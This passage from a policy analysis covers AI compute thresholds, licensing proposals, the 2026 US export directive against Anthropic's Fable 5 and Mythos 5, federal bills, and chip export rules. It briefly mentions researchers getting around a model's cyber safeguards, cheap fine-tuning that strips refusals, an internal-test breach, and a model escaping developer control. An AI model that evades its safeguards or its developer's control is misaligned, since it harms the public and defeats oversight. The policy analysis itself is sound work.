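Reinforcement learning after pre-training also complicates the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, people assumed pre-training used about 99% of the total compute. By 2025, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20%. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays below the American threshold if later training makes up 5% of the total, but crosses it at 15%.

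California and New York deal with this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their laws don't specify whether to count the computation used when one model writes training material for the next. They also don't specify how to treat a run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or an experimental technique that turns out to have no effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states will answer these questions differently, and that developers will exploit the gaps to stay just below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can set detailed calculation methods, which should at least give all member states the same answer.

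### When somebody else continues the training

Open weights allow one company to continue training a model that another company developed. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which on its own exceeds the threshold for systemic risk.

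The one-third limit protects the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, which would have little to add to a risk assessment. But the amount of compute used in a modification is a poor guide to its danger. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models would have to use about 600 times as much compute to reach the limit, and removing an ordinary model's refusals takes much less compute than that attack did.

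The American definitions leave a different gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. Both amounts count towards the threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and neither company meets that test. Read literally, both laws therefore leave the model with no responsible developer. A court or regulator might read them differently, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by making whoever completes the model responsible.

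No plausible change would bring a lone attacker within these laws, since a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model won't file a transparency report. Against this risk, a threshold can at most make the original developer consider such modifications before publishing the weights.

### Changing the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, which it can do without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on the other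 criteria for systemic risk had become less urgent. By April, tens of models were likely to cross 10²⁵ within months and the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was unchanged in the text in force at the end of July.

The delay is partly understandable, because there are good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and no single number can satisfy both. Companies are spending more on training, so 10²⁵ FLOP covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and a regulator that wants to concentrate on the leaders should raise it. But a dangerous capability also needs less compute as algorithms improve, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering that capability.

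SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so developers could train models with more compute without being covered. A threshold like this keeps smaller companies exempt, but it also exempts more capable models over time.

Updates to American thresholds will probably be slower. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. When it passed SB 53, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need another law.

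### Testing capabilities or ranking models

Regulators can also use compute as a first filter, then test capabilities to decide which models need closer attention. The AI Act already works partly this way. Developers can contest the presumption that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it is equivalent to the most advanced models. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, and the model's types of input and output.

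The EU's best answer to sparse and distilled models is its power to classify models that fall below the compute threshold. But someone first has to notice such a model and show that it is equivalent to models above the threshold. If officials start only when a published model turns out to be unusually good at hacking, people will have downloaded it before it is classified.

A lower compute threshold for a set of quick, inexpensive tests would catch more models early. Developers of models that scored low on dangerous abilities would have no further duties. But many harmless models would need testing, and a quick test could miss abilities that appear only with better tools or more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan question more generally whether legal triggers should refer directly to dangerous properties, because experts still disagree about what to measure and how much some of the results matter,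 and regulators need information before the answers are clear. Their objection is stronger for deception by models, where the evidence is contested, than for cyberattacks, where testers can count working exploits.

Another approach is to cover whichever models lead at the time. China's proposed rule includes the world's top ten in certain capabilities, so it would need no update as models improve. The United States also used a relative test in its January 2025 export rule, which restricted closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. It abandoned the rule in May 2025.

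A rule based on rankings stays up to date, but it doesn't necessarily target dangerous models. If 30 models can help build a biological weapon, a top-ten rule misses 20 of them, and if none can, it still covers ten. A developer may also not know its model's rank until others have tested it, and a competitor's release can change that rank overnight. There was a reason for the American exemption, since restricting a closed model achieves little when a better open one is available, but each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from control.

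### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate by their size and activities, such as total annual spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change faster than regulators can write rules for each one. A covered AI company would have duties for all its risky work, including small models, unreleased experiments and the protection of research secrets. A model such as o3-mini would fall under the same rules as the company's larger models.

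Spending on a whole research programme is also harder to hide than the cost of one model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total infrastructure investment at roughly $1.3 billion. A test based on total spending would probably cover DeepSeek, but one based on the cost of V3's training run might not.

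The revenue condition in California and New York works differently from this approach. A company has to meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so the revenue test only removes companies from the law's full reach. Even a large developer's published framework and reports on new models concern only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's whistleblower protection is broader, covering staff who warn of a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much compute was used to train it.

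Revenue is a particularly poor test for open-weight developers. A company that gives its models away may earn very little from them, yet it can't withdraw a dangerous one once it's released. A spending test avoids the revenue problem, but it would still miss a small group that builds something dangerous from another company's weights. It also gives a government no new power over foreign companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that regulating companies should replace every other rule, and they leave open how strict the companies' duties should be.

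### Thresholds and ceilings

The thresholds in these laws trigger duties, but a developer that crosses one may continue training. A compute ceiling would forbid training beyond a certain amount, either permanently or until developers could show that it was safe. None of the four laws in the table includes such a ceiling.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the best-known call for a deliberate slowdown, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter used GPT-4 as the limit and did not specify a compute threshold in FLOP.

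The argument for a ceiling on training compute is that if nobody can reliably predict what a much larger model will be able to do, and tests may miss some of its abilities, the only certain way to avoid creating a dangerous one is not to train models that large. A ceiling would also apply before there were any weights to steal or publish.

A cap on training compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If governments set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after two years developers could use 10²⁶ FLOP to build models that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁶. The cap would still slow progress, because developers couldn't add compute as well. To stop progress completely, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute used to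 train Llama 3.1 405B, and would restrict many companies that had never been near the frontier.

Errors also do more harm with a ceiling. If a threshold for duties is too low, a harmless company has to write reports and run tests, while a ceiling that is too low deprives the public of whatever the forbidden models would have offered in medicine, education and other fields. Training compute may therefore be accurate enough to trigger reporting duties but too crude to justify a ban. A ceiling would also need much stronger international monitoring, because a company can train a model in secret and gains more from doing so when its rivals obey the rule.

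Developers can slow down without a compute limit, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its internal work with Astra. A government could require a similar pause whenever tests showed a particular danger. Such a pause would affect fewer harmless models than a compute limit, but it would begin only after somebody had trained the model and recognised the danger.

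## Licensing and approval before release

The compute thresholds in force in Europe and California determine which developers must test their models, publish safety plans and report incidents. A developer that meets these requirements can generally release its model without waiting for approval. Licensing goes further by forbidding developers to train or release a model until an official gives permission.

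### From registration to a licence

Lawmakers and campaigners use words such as registration, certification and licensing loosely. The most useful way to tell them apart is by what the state may refuse under each.

| Form | What the developer must do | What the state may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put itself and its models on an official list | Nothing |
| Notification | Tell officials about a training run, a release or an incident | Nothing, though a waiting period gives them time to raise concerns |
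| Outside audit | Have an independent body check its work | Nothing, unless the state also approves the auditors |
| Certification | Prove that a model meets a standard | The certificate and any benefits that come with it |
| Licensing | Get permission to train or release a model | The permission itself |

*Certified Safe* uses "certification" as the aviation industry does. An airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified type of aircraft, so the scheme counts as a licence in this table.

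Many of the American bills of 2026 would let developers release models without prior approval but allow an official to order them to stop. A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before anyone can use it, whereas a stop order requires officials to show that the model is dangerous while people can already use it. Licensing becomes more like a stop order when officials have a deadline for rejecting a product. *Certified Safe* recounts that America's drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

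### Two proposals for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. A milder option was a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes developers who break the rules. The stricter option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially another to develop it. They expected self-regulation by companies to fall short, but warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation.

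Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how well they could control it, and to let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether and how to release the model. Officials could approve a model on condition that certain safeguards stay in place. Developers would repeat the assessment when they learned something important after release. The researchers also suggested a future standard against large jumps in capability from one generation to the next, which would give testers a better idea of what to look for.

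*Certified Safe* works out the procedure in more detail, for any model whose planned training compute exceeds a large threshold.

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will progress, and shows that it has put the agreed safety and security measures in place.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides write a certification basis and a certification plan. The regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one.
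3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments. The regulator verifies the results and checks them against the requirements.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of release, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

The regulator can stop a model before training or before release. During training, it can also estimate the model's abilities from checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through. If those abilities were rising much faster than the developer had forecast, officials would know early that they couldn't rely on the forecast.

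The proposal borrows from aviation on the grounds that frontier developers follow similar stages, few companies can afford to build such models, and these companies know far more about their models than the government does. It also cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft inspectors know which failures to test for largely because investigators have studied decades of crashes, and people who test AI models have a much shorter history to learn from.

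*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe release, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. It also raises the concern that developers will use uncertified models internally, which has since become more serious. A licence required only for public release would not have covered OpenAI's early internal use of Astra or the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

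### What a licence needs to work

A licensing office needs a test that finds the danger and a standard for how much danger is too much. It must also be competent enough to judge the evidence, independent enough to refuse a powerful company, and able to withdraw a permit later.

Testing is the hardest part, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. Agreeing on a standard is nearly as hard. OpenAI's Critical level is based on what a model can do, while a federal bill drafted by Anthropic is based on the harm it could cause. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from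 its developer's control.

Testers can check a capability standard more directly, but it covers only the capabilities its drafters thought of. A harm standard covers more, but officials have to estimate what attackers would do with the model and how well defenders would respond, and no laboratory test can measure either.

| What the licence needs | For a capability that nobody foresaw | For published weights |
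|---|---|---|
| A test | Usually fails, since nobody knows what to test for | Harder, since testers must remove the safeguards and train the model further |
| A standard | Fails if it lists capabilities, may work if it describes harm | Works, but has to allow for future tools and techniques |
| A competent, independent office | Helps experts recognise the danger sooner | Helps at home, but has little power over foreign developers |
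| A permit that officials can withdraw | Works if the developer still runs the model | Fails, because copies remain |

Regulators can partly make up for a weak pre-release test of a closed model by withdrawing its permit later. If someone discovers a dangerous capability three months after release, the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. Regulating an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the decision before publication, while officials can still require more testing or a staged release.

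### The American order of June 2026

In 2026, the United States government began to influence when developers released their models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June ruled out such oversight, at least formally.

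Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

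The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore describes what the first table calls notification, and only for developers who volunteer. The disclaimer prevents officials from using the section to create a licence, but it does not remove any powers they have under other laws.

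According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the framework could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short. The service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers.

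### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

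Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The government cited national security, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a possible concern that a group linked to China would gain access.

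There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the weakness had been general, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use the cyber abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Officials could also reverse the shutdown if they were wrong.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the weakness was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The company said it had received no written details of the concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order withdrew two models without removing the reported capability from the market.

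Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but it says that the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the emergency recall is hard to explain unless officials knew something they have not published.

Six days after the directive, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability as Anthropic's. They also asked whether Commerce had first told Anthropic to fix the problem, what would lead Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide. A developer could expect a licensing law to answer most of these questions in advance.

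The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but only if the technology itself is released, and someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or code.

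Commerce could reply that a user can distil a model from enough of its answers. The essay compares this with compiled software, which the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exempt even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

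### How the models returned

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web, Lutnick said that in return Anthropic had to search its models for security problems and fix them, tell the government about any malicious use it found, and take part in writing standards for later models.

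Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards. It offered staff and computing power for joint research.

The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so compulsory approval might well have let the same model through. But the government had no agreed way to judge a weakness found later. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four points: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to use them, and how easily others can find them. It is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google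 and other partners. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the score for added capability would have been low.

Withdrawing a permit also affects customers who did nothing wrong. Many companies had built Fable 5 into their software, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every tool that might call the model, including those that automatically switch to a supplier's newest version. They could still use Opus 4.8 instead. If every strong model needed a permit, customers would have good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

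### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. Axios reported that OpenAI had told officials such reviews were not sustainable.

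In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Developers who join can learn the rules, but the public can't see what the government asks of them or what happens if they refuse. The framework also appears to exclude open-weight models.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The government decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to everyone else. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of clear authority from Congress.

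The description fits Anthropic's case well. The June letter was a licence requirement, although it came after the release. When the government lifted the requirement, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it agreed to a request. Anthropic's models were still offline at the time, which suggests pressure but doesn't prove that OpenAI would have refused otherwise.

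This informal arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable to the companies that need one. Under a licensing law, a developer would know what to submit, when to expect an answer and where to appeal. Officials can adapt the informal arrangement to a new danger within days, but they can also apply it to one company and not another without explaining why.

### Audits and promises

Illinois has chosen a milder approach with SB 315, which will require developers to have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*, a summary of state and federal rules for frontier developers. An audit gives the public more than a company's own word, but it doesn't let the state refuse a release. And if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own plan, a company with a weak plan can pass.

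Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who checks AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in civil lawsuits, but they could still have released uncertified models. Certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, so the state would need to supervise them. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency. It is more modest, because enrolment mainly tells the public who the auditors are.

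In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with Trump that focuses on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump calls this "self-policing". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

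A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise but no law. The events of June may still give companies a reason to comply, because they know the government can make trouble for them in other ways. An auditor will also find it hard to criticise a developer that can replace it, unless someone else chooses the auditor or protects its contract.

### The bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. They differ mainly in who can stop a model and when.

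| Proposal | Main requirement | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models inside companies before internal or external use | The commerce secretary | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, based on outside verification | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised by one of its two original sponsors |
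| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down | The Homeland Security Department | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, public reports and regular outside reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| National AI Charter Act | A public charter for each AI company, and approval of high-risk systems | A new federal authority | Published outline, not yet a bill |

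Of the model bills, MONITOR is the purest example of licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider SAFE the strongest bill, partly because it covers models that companies use only internally. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. By comparison, about five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

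The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers would also need an annual audit, and those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies fall into this last group. The government would license the verifiers rather than the models. The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

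Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have applied to that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released. For incidents the bill does cover, defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

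Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal would license the company as well as its riskiest systems. She modelled it on the supervision of national banks, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to reapply every ten years. A company charter would catch risky work that a permit for each model might miss, but it would also make Congress decide which companies may compete.

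Another approach is to make it easier for developers to hold back models voluntarily. The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) describes a July bill that would let developers coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models after giving written notice. Officials would not need the power to refuse a release, but the arrangement would only work if developers wanted to wait.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Some Republicans are interested too. But Trump opposes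 anything he thinks would hold the industry back, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

### Objections to licensing

Large firms may shape a licence to suit themselves. They can afford lawyers and testers, and they employ many of the people who understand the models, so a licensing office that wants good advice will need to talk to them. Anthropic has written its own draft bill and is helping to design the scale for judging weaknesses in safeguards. A threshold like FRONTIER's partly addresses this objection, because a requirement that applies only to five much larger companies can't shut out a smaller one. But those five could still get a standard that they already meet and that their next serious competitor will find expensive. An office with its own testers would depend less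 on the large firms, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Delay is a stronger objection to long reviews than to short ones. If a review took as long as the FDA's for a new drug, open-weight models might catch up before it ended, and the public would get a model no better than one it could already download. The American interventions in 2026 were much shorter. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 received clearance 12 days after its limited preview. Reviews of a few weeks would place some burden on developers without making their models obsolete.

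A deadline can limit the delay, but lawmakers have to decide what happens if officials miss it. Automatic approval after a missed deadline is reasonable for a closed model because officials can still intervene later. It is much riskier for open weights, since an overworked office could let through a model that nobody had finished testing, and the release could not be undone. Giving the office enough staff to meet the deadline is the fairer solution for open developers.

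The government can justify keeping its cyber test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions and attackers might learn from them. That doesn't justify withholding the procedure, the deadlines or the general standard. Officials could also publish each decision with the sensitive details removed. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick offered to hear the evidence in a classified meeting, so the administration could share it with them without making it public.

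The dispute with Anthropic made the risk of political abuse more than theoretical. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration had also been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

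The public evidence doesn't establish that the June directive was retaliation. Amazon's researchers had found a real weakness, officials asked OpenAI to limit its model too, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. But nobody outside the government can rule out retaliation, because Commerce never published its reasons. A licensing law could require written reasons and allow an appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring the government to persuade a judge before it can stop a model, which protects companies better but could delay action by hours or days in an emergency. A short emergency order that expired unless a judge confirmed it would reduce both the delay and the risk to companies.

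The remaining problem is that the tests are weak. Suppose an office reviews 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of harmless ones. It will reject about two harmless models a year, and the chance that it approves at least one dangerous model within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Without the office, developers would have released all five dangerous models. For closed models this is a large improvement, because officials can withdraw the one or two that were wrongly approved once someone notices the danger.

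Mistakenly approving an open-weight release is permanent, so the office would want a much stricter test for open weights. If that test caught 99% of dangerous models, the chance of approving at least one dangerous model in five years would fall to about 5%. But if it also failed 40% of harmless models, the office would reject seven or eight of them a year, and foreign competitors could publish similar models without approval.

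## Controls on chips, hosts and users after release

A licensing office can refuse to approve a model's release, but it can't undo the release once it has happened. After a capable model is public, governments can still control some of what people need to get and run it, such as chips, rented servers and download sites. They can also set conditions for the next release, hold someone liable for misuse, and protect the likely targets of that misuse.

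### What chip controls limit

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives, or will give, certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Older controls restricted sales of advanced chips to companies from certain countries but left it unclear how far those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule aims to limit both the training and the running of advanced models.

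The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750, which also applies to the H200, a version with more memory.

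Running a published model takes far fewer chips. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, so a copy needs at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot used a 4-bit format for the weights, according to Nvidia's catalogue. At 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is larger because the format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of 32 weights, and some parts of the network probably use more bits.

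| Version of Kimi K3 | Memory for the weights | Chips for one copy | Copies on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 18 H100s | 41 |
| As published | 1.56 TB | 20 H100s | 37 |
| As published, at a usable speed | 1.56 TB | 12 to 16 H200s | 46 to 62 |
| Compressed to about 2.5 bits | about 0.88 TB | about 11 H100s | about 68 |

The third row uses an estimate from Raymond (2026), *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, which includes the extra memory that a model needs while running and puts the cost of such a system at 100 to 200 million yen. The last row is based on *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a version that users compressed after the release. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, but it can reduce the hardware needed to run the model even after its developer has published it.

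Training takes much more computing power. If each chip does 350 trillion useful operations a second, 750 chips do about 8.3 × 10²⁴ in a year. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take them about five months. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese model by October, would take 2.4 years, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 12 years. A company that obeys the limit can still train a model like the leading open ones of 2024, but not a competitive new flagship. The limit hardly affects someone who wants to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took 17 hours on two chips.

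The rule also limits how many people a company can serve. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card, lists 104 billion active parameters, so generating one token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. In theory, 750 chips could generate about 1.3 million tokens a second, enough to give about 40,000 people 30 tokens a second each. Real systems are slower because much of their time goes to moving weights through memory. A Chinese company with tens of millions of users would need far more rented chips than the limit allows, but a hacking group could do a lot of damage with one copy of the model.

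A company can get around the limit more easily when running models than when training them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit counts the chips in a single data centre, or in several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so splitting the run among unlinked centres isn't practical. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could rent 700 chips in each of several unrelated centres and serve different customers from each. Chip controls can slow the development of new models and make heavy use harder, but they do little to stop a determined person from using a model that is already public.

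Much of the work of complying falls on businesses outside China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to check who ultimately owns each customer and to add up the computing power each group of customers uses. It also advises lenders to check for export violations before they finance a data centre. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, but Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this, so even a company that supplies computing to an online shop may need legal advice.

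The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think resellers there may pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence while an exempt American competitor in Malaysia does not, even if neither has a Chinese customer.

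A court may strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and that the bureau supported a bill to extend its authority. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If a court decided that the bureau needed that extra authority, the limits on renting would be the most vulnerable part of the rule, while the older controls on selling chips would remain.

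The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That classification applied to the most capable closed models, so removing it doesn't affect weights that anyone can download, but it does make American policy rely more heavily on hardware controls.

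### Companies that rent out computing power

The chip rule depends on data centres knowing their customers. Suppliers have to ask a foreign data centre whether companies from listed countries own or control any of its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the centre refuses to answer or can't, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. The government took a similar approach in January, when it set conditions for limited chip sales to China. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

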